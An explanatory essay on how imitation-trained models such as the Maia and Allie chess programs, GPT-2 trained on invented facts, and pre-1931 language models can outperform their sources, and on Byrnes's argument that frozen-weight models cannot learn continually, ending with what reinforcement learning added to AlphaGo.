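The version of the chess model Maia that imitates players rated about 1100 plays better than they do. Dominik Klein's *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives its rating in fast games on Lichess as 1487. In notes reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the developers say the models are stronger than the players they copy because they make the average move of a player at that rating. More precisely, the models benefit from playing the most common move, since sampling from the whole range of moves would give average results. The advantage may be smaller than Klein's figure suggests. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) matched Maia versions to their human opponents and found that Maia performed at 1251 against players rated about 1100.

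Zhang and colleagues set out to train networks that play chess better than the people they imitate. From about a billion Lichess games, they selected those by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500, and trained a separate network with 50 million weights on each set. The networks learned to predict the written record of a game one character at a time, without being given ratings, rules or a picture of the board. Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish at three of its weaker settings, and lost a game if it couldn't produce a legal move in five attempts.

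At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though elsewhere the paper gives the first network's rating as about 1450. Even at 1450, its expected score against a player rated 1000 would be about 93%, so it was far better than the best players in its data. It did not have this advantage at high temperatures. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players at any temperature.

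Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to judge the moves of the network trained on players rated up to 1000, to see where the improvement came from. The network chose Stockfish's preferred move 22.6% of the time at temperature 1 and 29.6% of the time at 0.001. Lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. The gain was large in a few positions and small in most, as one would expect if weak players do reasonably well until they make a serious blunder, and blunder in different ways.

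Some of the improvement may have come from removing the network's own errors rather than the players'. A network that has learned chess imperfectly will give some probability to moves that hardly any player would make, and a low temperature removes those moves too.

### Why did the third model fail?

Zhang and colleagues think the games of players rated up to 1500 weren't diverse enough. They see a player rated 1000 as roughly a 1500 player with random mistakes added, so cancelling out the mistakes leaves 1500-level play. But they think a 1500 player lacks knowledge that a 2000 player has, and cancelling out mistakes doesn't supply it.

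They measured diversity by how widely players' choices spread in the same position:

$$\frac{-\sum_{y} p(y)\log_2 p(y)}{\log_2 n}$$

Here *p(y)* is the share of players who chose move *y*, and *n* is the number of legal moves. The result is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if the players choose evenly among all legal moves. With 30 legal moves, the result is 0.39 for the three players with different blunders and 0.20 for the three with the same blunder. In the real games, diversity fell as the rating limit rose, as the account predicts.

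That is fairly weak support. The measure doesn't show whether players agree on a good move or a bad one, since a 60–40 split gets the same score whichever move is better. It also covers only positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. And better players differ from worse ones in many ways besides diversity.

Network size alone doesn't seem to explain why all three networks stopped near 1500. In a tournament reported in *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), Badanin's chess model scored 89% against the network trained on players up to 1500, but only 72% against Chess-GPT, a different network of the same size that also reads games character by character. Those scores put Chess-GPT roughly 200 points ahead of the other network, though the two networks' training differed in other ways.

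Abreu and colleagues tested diversity more directly, with invented facts. They took a real database of 54,500 facts linking about 25,000 people, places and things, and had GPT-4o-mini replace all the names with fictional ones. They then simulated experts who each knew a set share of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. A false belief replaced one name in a fact with another of the same type, so an expert who was wrong about where someone died would still name a place. The experts wrote paragraphs made of sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss," and Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 10 million of these paragraphs.

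With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model completed over 80% of the facts correctly at temperature 0, but stayed close to the experts' 20% at temperature 1. On a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the truth, while the other 80 gave many different wrong names. A model trained on just one of these experts couldn't have improved on them at any temperature, because an individual expert's false beliefs never changed. The improvement therefore depended heavily on the number of independent sources. The experts were independent by design, whereas people copy one another and read the same books.

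### Imitating grandmasters

Stronger players' results don't entirely fit the diversity account. The strongest version of Maia learned from players rated about 1900, but it performed at 2138 against people rated about 2500 in games that Zhang, Jacob and colleagues organised. That gap of more than 200 points is surprising if the games of players rated 1500 already lack the diversity that the account requires. Part of the gap may be error, because such estimates are rough when one side loses most of its games.

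Against top players, however, imitation clearly falls short. Allie, the main program in that study, has 355 million weights and learned from 91 million Lichess games labelled with the players' ratings, so users can choose the level it plays at. The study measured how well different versions played against people rated about 2500, who are in the top 0.5% on Lichess.

| Version | Performance |
|---|---|
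| Maia, strongest version | 2138 |
| Allie, sampling at temperature 1 | 2136 |
| Allie, always the likeliest move | 2260 |
| Allie, fixed amount of search | 2318 |
| Allie, more search where people think longer | 2528 |

Allie gained about 120 points by playing the most likely move, but it still played 240 points below the level it was supposed to imitate. It had learned which moves strong players make but not the calculation behind them, and it chose each move in a single pass through the network. Once it could look ahead along an average of 50 continuations per move, it caught up with its opponents. It judged the resulting positions by what it had learned from the outcomes of human games, so all its knowledge still came from people. But it was no longer purely imitating them, because it was searching for moves that win.

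Badanin found something similar with models that imitate individual players. He trained a chess model on games by players rated at least 2200, then made 14 copies and trained each one further on the games of a single top player. Thirteen of the copies became better at predicting their player's moves, but none became much stronger. All 14 stayed within 40 points of the original model's rating of 1890. These ratings were measured against a weakened Stockfish and are not comparable with human ratings. The copy of Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, moved furthest towards its player's choices and lost the most strength, falling to 1850.

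Network design doesn't seem to keep an imitator at a human level. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) used one design for two purposes. Trained on human games, the network became Maia-3, which predicts 57.1% of people's moves on a test, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia. Trained on games that the engine Leela Chess Zero had played against itself, it made Leela over 100 points stronger and helped it beat Stockfish in tournaments. Leela also searches ahead, so the comparison isn't clean, but it shows how much depends on what a network learns from. More accurate imitation made Maia-3 a better model of human players, including their mistakes.

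### Asking the right expert

Denoising assumes that everyone answers the same questions, but people on the web choose what to write about, and lawyers write more about law than chemists do. Even a perfectly faithful imitator can therefore outperform each person it imitates across a range of subjects, because it learns law mostly from lawyers and chemistry mostly from chemists.

Suppose two specialists each score 0.9 in their own field and 0.1 in the other's. Over both fields, either of them averages 0.5. If each wrote half the text in each field, their imitator would also average 0.5. But if the specialist writes 90% of the text in each field, the imitator scores

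$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

without any change in temperature. In this example, the imitator beats both specialists whenever each writes more than half the text in their own field.

Outperforming people through selection makes the imitator only modestly superior to them. A printed encyclopaedia outperforms each of its contributors in the same way, and nobody thinks it is cleverer than they are. The imitator's score of 0.82 is still below the 0.9 that a specialist scores in their own field. But this kind of breadth matters a lot for general intelligence. It also explains much of why chatbots impress people, since they can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky in one conversation.

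For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that an imitator can outperform both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

Here *r_a(x)* is the reward *a* earns on input *x*, and *g(a | x)* is the probability that *a* is the one who wrote about *x*. The experts have to write more, on the whole, about the inputs they handle better. For the two specialists, the expression equals 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64.

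This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose *a* scores 0.9 on everything, *b* scores 0.5 on everything, and *a* writes 90% of the text. The expression equals 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32, which is positive, but the imitator scores 0.86, less than *a*, because *b*'s answers are worse everywhere. To outperform both experts, the imitator has to gain more from *b* where *b* is better than it loses where *b* is worse, and the same has to hold for *a*. The inequality is the sum of these two requirements, so it can hold even when one of them fails.

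Abreu and colleagues also tested selection with their invented facts, which they divided into 5,000 clusters. Each expert knew 1% or 10% of all the facts and was more reliable in some clusters than in others. A setting, *α*, controlled how closely experts kept to what they knew. At *α* = 1, an expert who was right about 30% of a cluster wrote down 30% of the facts from that cluster that came up. At *α* = 0.8, an expert who knew nothing about a cluster still wrote down 20% of them. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect at both levels of knowledge, and it rose as experts kept more closely to what they knew.

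The researchers studied selection because people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions, so their errors don't cancel out. But when they describe the experiment, they don't specify that experts shared false beliefs, so some of the high accuracy may have come from scattered errors cancelling out again. Real writers also don't always keep to what they know. On some subjects, the people with a mistaken theory write far more than those who could correct it.

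### Joining facts that nobody held together

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to thick blood, while others reported that fish oil thins blood. Hardly anyone had read both groups of papers. Using only published facts, Swanson suggested that fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's, a conclusion that no single source contained. A clinical trial later found some benefit.

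Abreu and colleagues tested whether a model can make connections of this kind by itself. For example, they asked which award the screenwriter of an invented film had received. Answering requires knowing who wrote the film and what that person won, and in the final test no expert knew both facts. The model, a Llama with a billion weights, had learned the individual facts from 6 million paragraphs. It had also trained on 80,000 two-step facts for which a single expert knew both parts, so the format was not new to it.

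The model knew the single facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of the new two-step questions correctly. Simple shortcuts, such as giving the most common answer of the right type for that kind of question, would have scored 20%. Writing the single facts in more varied ways raised the score to 37%. When the model could name the screenwriter before naming the award, it scored over 60%. As Abreu and colleagues point out, writing down the middle step turns the problem into one of selection, because for each step, some expert knew the answer.

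They also offer a theoretical reason to expect success. A learner could memorise every two-step fact separately, or it could memorise the single facts and learn one rule for joining them. If it prefers the simplest solution that fits its data, it will choose the rule once

$$|D| \ge |F| + c$$

where |*D*| is the number of two-step facts in training, |*F*| the number of single facts and *c* a fixed cost for learning the rule. In the experiment |*D*| was 80,000 and |*F*| about 54,500, so unless *c* was very large, the rule was simpler. A learner that worked as the theory assumes should then have got nearly every question right. The model's 34% suggests that real networks don't choose the simplest solution so reliably, at least when they have to join the facts without writing anything down.

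### Learning from a weaker teacher

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a related effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know whether people will be able to train AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model as a stand-in for the people. The small model labelled examples of a task, mistakes included, and a larger model learned to imitate its labels. The larger model generally did better than its teacher, though not as well as it would have done with correct labels. They measured its progress as

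$$\frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

where the ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. For example, if the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has closed half the gap.

Zhang and colleagues cite this as further evidence that models can improve on the sources of their training data. But this is a different kind of improvement, because the larger model had already learned much of what it needed in pre-training, and the labels probably showed it which of its abilities to use. It outperformed the model that produced the labels, but not necessarily the people who wrote its pre-training text.

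The effect also depends on the student being an imperfect imitator, because a perfect one would copy the teacher's mistakes and end up no better than the teacher. The student does better when the truth is easier for it to learn than the teacher's errors are. That may be why the larger model in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* could learn from reasoning that ended in wrong answers.

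### Beyond chess

A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, so many players will choose the same one, and the imitator can in effect take a vote among them by picking the most common move. Answers in ordinary language rarely match word for word. Suppose 60 doctors out of 100 make the right diagnosis, each in different words, and the other 40 all give the same wrong diagnosis in the same words. The most likely text is then the wrong diagnosis, even though most of the doctors were right.

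One solution is to sample many complete answers and count the conclusions instead of the words. Abreu and colleagues mention earlier work in which this improved language models' results. The method works well when an answer ends in a number or a name, but it is hard to apply to essays or business plans, since no two would be the same and the best parts might come from different samples.

Zhang and colleagues also tried low temperatures outside chess, on a reading test with questions about Wikipedia passages. Models with 163 million to 7 billion weights gave better answers at lower temperatures. The experiment didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training text, so it doesn't show whether the models outperformed those people.

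Shared errors limit all these methods. Denoising strengthens a mistake that most people make. Selection can correct it only if someone who knows better has written about the subject and the model gives that person's text enough weight. Joining facts doesn't help if one of the facts is wrong in every source.

The three methods also don't give a model a skill that none of its sources has. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert, and Abreu and colleagues' framework doesn't cover what they call skill discovery. Prediction can reward such skills, as in the example of the list of primes, but these experiments don't show a model acquiring one. The closest case is the two-step questions, which only required the model to combine two known facts.

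Favouring common answers can hinder discovery. If one mathematician in a thousand would see the key step in a proof, a faithful imitator takes that step about once in a thousand attempts. At a temperature near zero, it almost never does, because it chooses a more common idea instead. Sampling a thousand times at temperature 1 would probably produce the step at least once, but the model would then need a way to recognise it that doesn't depend on how many people would have thought of it.

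## Can an imitator learn to go on learning, as people do?

A mathematician who has found the key step in one proof will spot similar steps sooner in the next. A language model that writes the same step loses it when the conversation ends, because its weights normally stay fixed after training. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories. These models lack continual learning, which means acquiring lasting knowledge and skills during use, with new ones building on earlier ones. The working definition of general intelligence includes learning new tasks, so it matters whether imitation can supply this ability.

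An imitator of human text might learn to go on learning. People write as they learn, in student forums and laboratory notebooks, so a good enough imitator should imitate their learning too. In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that it wouldn't.

### Joe today and Joe next month

Byrnes starts with systems that clearly do learn. In 2013 DeepMind trained a network to play Atari games such as Breakout. It began with random weights, estimated how many points each move would lead to, played, and corrected its estimates:

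$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here *Q(s,a)* is the estimated future score from making move *a* in situation *s*, *r* is the points the move earned, *s'* is the situation it led to, *γ* discounts later points and *α* sets the size of the correction. Suppose the network's estimate for moving left is 2 points, but the move earns 1 point and the network's estimate for what follows is 3 more. With *γ* at 1 and *α* at 0.1, the new estimate for moving left is 2.2. The correction changes the network's weights, so it also changes its estimates for similar situations. After millions of corrections the network plays well, though nobody showed it how. Byrnes thinks people learn over a lifetime in a broadly similar way.

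Suppose a developer trains a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, to predict every move this player made as it went from random play to skilled play. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play. The original player, if left running, might keep improving for another ten million moves. Byrnes says the transformer would not keep improving, even with a context window long enough to hold all ten million.

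The original improves by changing its weights. The frozen copy can change only its activations, the temporary numbers a network computes as it reads. These would have to reproduce what happens to the original's weights over millions of updates, each depending on the one before. Training can only find the best imitator among the functions a transformer can compute, and Byrnes doesn't believe any of those comes close to running a whole different learning algorithm for that long. His claim is about what is practical, and he grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do it, because it could consider every possible program, including the player's own learning rule.

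He concludes that the only practical way to find out where millions of updates lead is to make them, and that a system making them is running the learning algorithm itself. In his human example, a language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. But it can't imitate the learning Joe does during that month, at least not in a way that would extend to Joe spending years building a field that nobody has written about.

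Two thought experiments illustrate the claim. The first borrows the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The data centre is sealed off for the equivalent of 100 years, with a virtual world for the AIs inside to live in. If they learn as people do, Byrnes expects whoever opens it to find new sciences and new schools of philosophy. He doesn't expect this from language models with fixed weights, however long their context windows. He thinks future models might keep up with people over a single minute, because people can't learn much in a minute either.

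In the second, a developer removes linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training text, then puts linear algebra textbooks into its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. The concepts in linear algebra depend on one another, so a sentence about eigenvectors means nothing to someone who doesn't know what a matrix is. A student gets past this over weeks or months, as sentences that made no sense begin to describe things she half understands, but the model's weights don't change as it reads.

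Byrnes says that none of this makes language models stupid or rules out their scaling to superintelligence. He also leaves open whether repeatedly retraining a language model could produce a continual learner, since the learning would then come from the code that updates the weights. In the discussion that followed, he added that RL can't teach a frozen model to learn continually either. This follows from his reasoning, which applies to frozen weights however they were set. As one critic pointed out, that makes it an argument about transformers more than about imitation. Byrnes also doubts that a closed group of models could invent useful concepts and train them into its own weights, but he gives no argument for this.

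### Can notes replace new weights?

A model can keep some of what it learns in written notes. If it finds a bug in an odd place, it can write down where to look next time and read the note later. Byrnes replies that a note is only more text in the context window, like extra pages in the textbook. Even if the student could send her notes back to herself at the start of the course, she would still have to spend the weeks learning.

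Byrnes's deeper reason is that a network can carry out only so many sequential steps for each token. A transformer passes each token up through a stack of layers. Each layer can use what the layers below it computed about this token and earlier ones, but nothing travels from a higher layer back to a lower one. If understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, and that requires understanding matrices, the layers have to build up all three in order. He thinks there are too few layers to do this for a whole unfamiliar subject.

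Writing tokens partly overcomes this limit, because the model reads its own output from the bottom layer up. A model with *L* layers that writes *T* tokens can carry out up to *T* × *L* sequential steps, so 100 layers and 10,000 tokens allow a million steps. But each return to the bottom layer goes through a single token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, while the activations at the top layer consist of thousands of numbers. Byrnes's critics think a model could manage with this bottleneck, but Byrnes thinks it would write notes that it couldn't understand on the next pass.

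One critic pointed out that transformers keep the activations they computed for earlier tokens and use them in later passes, so the next pass doesn't start from nothing. After a clear explanation of matrices, the stored activations might contain a usable representation of the idea, which later tokens could draw on much as they draw on weights. I think this is the most important reply, and it weakens the picture of a model that processes its notes from scratch each time. But it doesn't remove the limit, because each layer can use only what the layers below it produced, and the low layers have done little processing by then.

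RL might train a model to use this mechanism well, by rewarding explanations that suit the model's own early layers, or by rewarding the model for noticing that it hasn't absorbed a passage and looking for a better one. The critic who suggested this admits that current models are bad at it and that RL would be an inefficient way to teach it. He adds that automating AI research may not require learning anything as large as linear algebra, since most of the concepts needed are already in the training text.

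Byrnes similarly says that a person who had read code around the clock for a century could do an eight-hour programming job without learning anything new. If so, the limit he describes would rarely show in ordinary work, so watching models do such work is a poor test for it.

Another critic proposed using imitation to find the learning algorithm. Engineers would write down a family of algorithms that update weights, then search for the one whose behaviour best matches a person's. Byrnes accepts that this could work in principle. The system would use a learning algorithm found through imitation, and it would keep updating its weights. But the proposal assumes that engineers can write down a family that includes human learning, or something close to it.

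The linear algebra experiment would test much of this disagreement, but Byrnes says nobody has run it. It needs a control, the same model after further training on the same textbooks. If that version could solve the problems and the version with the books in context couldn't, the frozen weights would be the cause. If both failed, the model might be too weak, or a few textbooks might be too little to train on. The sealed data centre scenario could be tested for a month, though not for a century. Byrnes's view that real understanding has to be in the weights is harder to test, unless he specifies in advance what a model without such understanding would get wrong.

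### Learning inside the context window

Models do learn something from their context, as GPT-3 did from the examples in its prompts. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, 2022) offers a partial explanation. It shows that a transformer can use its activations to carry out steps of gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting weights in training.

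Take a context with *N* examples of a rule *y* = *wx*, where the model has to work out *w*. Starting from *w* = 0, one step of gradient descent on the squared error sets *w* to (*η*/*N*) Σ *y_i x_i*, where *η* is the step size. The prediction for a new *x* is then

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\,x)$$

This adds up the answers in the examples, each weighted by the product of its own *x_i* and the new *x*. A simplified form of attention, the operation transformers use to compare tokens, computes sums of this kind. A transformer with this attention can therefore perform one step per layer. Suppose the true rule is *y* = 2*x*, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and *η* is 0.2. The estimate of *w* goes from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, halving its distance from 2 with each step.

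Ten layers would be plenty for that problem, but not for a subject in which you have to understand each idea before you can understand the next. Byrnes himself cites this result as an example of the brief learning that activations can imitate.

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), by Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind, comes much closer to his Breakout example. They recorded RL agents as they learned many related tasks, then trained a transformer to predict the agents' actions from long stretches of these histories. On new tasks of the same kind, the transformer's scores rose from one attempt to the next, even though its weights were frozen. The researchers concluded that it had absorbed the learning algorithm.

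Byrnes calls the paper misleading. In one of its tasks, an agent must find an invisible goal in a room. A transformer trained on many histories of such attempts could learn to search until it finds the goal, then head straight there on every later attempt. Its scores would rise, but it would have learned a good strategy for this kind of game rather than a general way to learn.

He suggests separating the two by training the imitator only on recordings made while the teacher still plays badly, then checking whether it goes on to play better than anything in them. Nobody in the discussion could point to a published case where an imitator did this. A commenter cited *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* (2023), in which the imitator's scores climb faster than its teacher's, but then accepted that he had misread the graph. The teacher had probably kept improving beyond the part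 shown, so the imitator may only have copied its later play. I think Byrnes has the stronger case, though the lack of a published success is weaker evidence than a failed attempt would be.

In a much smaller experiment, another commenter trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory forward from step to step, to imitate a standard strategy for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Although training covered only 50 rounds, he reports that the network kept learning until round 100. But the strategy needs only a count and an average for each machine, so it is far easier to reproduce than another network's changing weights.

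For language models, the closest equivalent of the linear algebra test uses Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and hardly any presence on the web. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. The model gets a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences in its context window, then has to translate new sentences. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro did about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. This result is weaker evidence against Byrnes than it first appears. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit came from the book's translated examples and very little from its explanations of grammar. The concepts in those explanations, such as verbs and suffixes, also weren't new to the models, because they appear in other grammars in their training data.

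### Updating weights during use

If the context window isn't enough, developers could keep changing the weights. They already do this slowly, by training each new model on text that includes what people did with the last one. One commenter suggested a faster way, in which a model would learn a job in context for a few months and developers would then train the successful results into its weights. A context window of ten million tokens would be long enough for this, since it would hold about a year of a teacher's speech.

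Neural networks used to be bad at continual learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an overview by a researcher in the field, describes two classic obstacles. In catastrophic forgetting, training on a new task ruins performance on earlier ones. In loss of plasticity, earlier training makes the network worse at learning anything new. The overview argues that both have become much less serious. Larger networks forget less, partly because the changes for different tasks overlap less in a wide network, and broad pre-training reduces forgetting further. Language models already go through several stages of training on very different data, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before.

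Language models are still weak at cumulative learning, according to the overview. Someone who knows hundreds of mathematical concepts learns the next one faster, and learning it may improve their understanding of the old ones. Language models have trained on far more tasks than any person, yet they can't reliably learn a whole new field as efficiently as that experience might suggest.

Researchers have tried several ways to move knowledge from context into weights. In context distillation, the model trains to give the answers without a document that it gave with the document in view:

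$$\min_{\theta'} \; D\big(P_{\theta}(\,\cdot \mid c, x)\,\big\|\,P_{\theta'}(\,\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here *c* is the document, *x* is a question, *θ* is the old set of weights, *θ'* is the new one, and *D* measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are. The model is still imitating, but now it copies a version of itself that has just read the document. This can make knowledge last, but it can't add understanding that the model lacked even when it could read the document. If Byrnes is right about linear algebra, distilling a textbook that the model couldn't follow would achieve little. Methods in which the model first writes out further inferences from a text, and then trains on those, have a better chance of adding understanding.

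Other work tries to make the updates faster or more selective. Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, published in February 2026, trains a second network that immediately turns a document into a small set of extra weights for the language model, instead of using many steps of ordinary training. SEAL, a 2025 project at MIT, has a model generate its own training data and trains it to generate data that improves its performance.

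Byrnes doesn't count methods like Doc-to-LoRA as real continual learning. He reserves the term for learners that can go from random weights to expert level, invent things nobody has shown them and keep building on those inventions. That is the right standard for learners sealed off for a century, but it is too strict for most jobs. An assistant that remembered how a firm's accounts work and got better at handling them every month would be learning in the ordinary sense.

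The overview leaves open how much is still missing. Notes, retrieval and distillation may together be enough. The main obstacle would then be cost, since updating a large model often, or separately for each user, is expensive. Or models may need to learn across every timescale. Brains change their connections over periods from milliseconds to a lifetime, whereas a language model has one system for the current context and another for everything else.

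### Models trained only on old text

Removing linear algebra from a modern corpus would be difficult because traces of it turn up in so many subjects. It is easier to train only on text written before a certain date. The writer Adam Mastroianni, quoted in Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*, imagines an AI in ancient Greece that has absorbed all human knowledge. Asked how to land on the moon, it says that nobody can, because the moon is a god. Several groups have now built less extreme versions of such an AI, so it is possible to test whether a model can come up with or learn ideas newer than its training text.

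The largest such model in published comparisons is talkie, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). That is about 4% of the number of tokens used to pre-train Olmo 3. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on about 2.6 passes over 54 billion tokens, nearly all from books in Harvard's library (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026, *A Language Model from 1913*).

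These models are useful as tests only if no later text got into their training data. Luo and colleagues gave five historical models short descriptions of 1,744 events and asked what each event was and when it happened. The third column counts answers with the right year and some correct information beyond the description. The fourth uses a looser standard that doesn't require the year, to catch more leaks.

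| Model | Training text ends | Earlier events recalled (strict) | Later events recalled (loose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, assistant version | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger instruction set | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, assistant version | 1900 | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A low figure in the last column is weak evidence against leaks in the weaker models, because they recall hardly anything from their own period either. The test also misses some leaks. Levine and colleagues found that an earlier version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal laws, and that the current version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

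Text written after the cutoff date can get into the training data in several ways. Library catalogues sometimes date a journal by its first issue, so volumes from decades later pass the date filter. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to such misdated volumes. Editors also add modern introductions to old books. Newer AI systems for reading scanned pages make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the project's standard base model includes some text from after 1900, which is why its developer trained this one separately.

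Developers can also look for a model's cut-off without asking it questions, by measuring how badly it predicts accounts of different years. Levine and colleagues did this with nearly 5,000 event descriptions from *The New York Times*. The loss per byte rose after 1930, most noticeably for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Differences in style can distort the measure, so *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a model of classical Chinese, takes its main result from a single history that covers years on both sides of the cut-off.

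### What the old models can pick up

The best evidence so far on whether a model can learn ideas newer than its training text is a programming test. Levine and colleagues used models trained on text from before 1931, none of which should have described a digital computer. They showed the models a few Python programs as examples, then gave them 100 attempts at each of a set of standard programming problems. The models solved some of the problems, and results improved slowly with model size, but they did far worse than models of the same design trained on web text, which includes code.

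All the correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, talkie was given a function that moves each letter five places forward in the alphabet and had to write one that undoes it. It copied the line and changed a plus sign to a minus. That takes some grasp of what undoing an operation means, in a notation the model had never trained on. But it is much less than building on a new subject, and the results so far fit Byrnes's prediction.

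However, the models' weakness could also come from their small size and poorly transcribed training text. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised that to 70%. TypewriterLM scored 27.9% on a set of harder school science questions, where guessing would get about 25%. A model that weak might fail to learn Python from a textbook whether the textbook was in its context window or its training data. Nobody has yet reported a comparison of the two.

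Modern tests also put models trained on old text at a disadvantage. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday multiple-choice questions in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Levine and colleagues found that removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap between talkie and a modern twin. They say they expect to gather enough old text to train a model as capable as the original ChatGPT, which would be a much fairer subject for these experiments.

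Reaching a new idea unaided is harder than absorbing one. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. His colleague Tom Zahavy argues in a position paper, covered in The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, that a language model could probably derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions but would never arrive at the assumptions themselves. Models learn from errors, and Newton's physics had almost none. Astronomers had attributed the one known anomaly, a small shift in Mercury's orbit, to an undiscovered planet, and Zahavy expects a model would have done the same. Einstein got his starting point by imagining how it would feel to fall freely.

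That is a reasonable account of why relativity was difficult, but nearly every physicist of the time would also have failed this test. A model could fall short of Einstein and still learn as well as an ordinary scientist. The test is also hard to run without giving away the answer, because anyone who knows relativity can steer a model towards it through their choice of questions.

Discoveries closer to the existing literature would make better first tests. *GPT-1905* was trained on about 40 billion tokens, including text on Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron but nothing on special relativity, which appeared in 1905 and drew heavily on problems Lorentz was working on. The related GPT-1900 project combines imitation with reinforcement learning (RL). Its model is trained on old books, then physics texts from before 1900, then examples of instructions and answers,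 and finally with RL aimed at making discoveries.

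## What does reinforcement learning add to imitation?

The clearest measurements of what reinforcement learning (RL) adds to imitation come from games. Researchers have trained networks to copy human players, improved them with RL, and then had the two versions play each other.

### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, began as an imitator. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the move a person had made. It was right 57.0% of the time on positions outside its training data. They then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself. The rule for adjusting the weights hardly changed:

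$$\Delta\sigma \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(a \mid s)}{\partial \sigma} \qquad\qquad \Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

The left-hand rule is imitation, which shifts the weights *σ* to make the human move *a* more likely in position *s*. The right-hand rule is RL. Here the network with weights *ρ* chose the move *a_t* itself, and *z_t* is +1 if it went on to win the game and −1 if it lost. RL therefore makes every move of a won game more likely, including the bad ones. These errors average out over many games because good moves appear more often in games the network wins.

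The RL version won more than 80% of its games against the version trained only by imitation, a lead of about 240 rating points. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 continuations before each move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

In the full AlphaGo program, which looks ahead, the imitator was a better source of moves to consider than the network trained with RL. Silver and colleagues say this is probably because people choose a variety of promising moves, whereas RL concentrates on the single best one. RL has a similar effect on language models.

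A later program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started it with random weights and had it play itself. Before each move, it ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, which usually led to a much stronger choice than the network's initial prediction. They then trained the network to predict that choice, using the cross-entropy loss, and to predict who would win. The network was still learning by imitation, but it was imitating the stronger player it became when it used search. As the network improved, the search improved too, which gave the network stronger choices to imitate.

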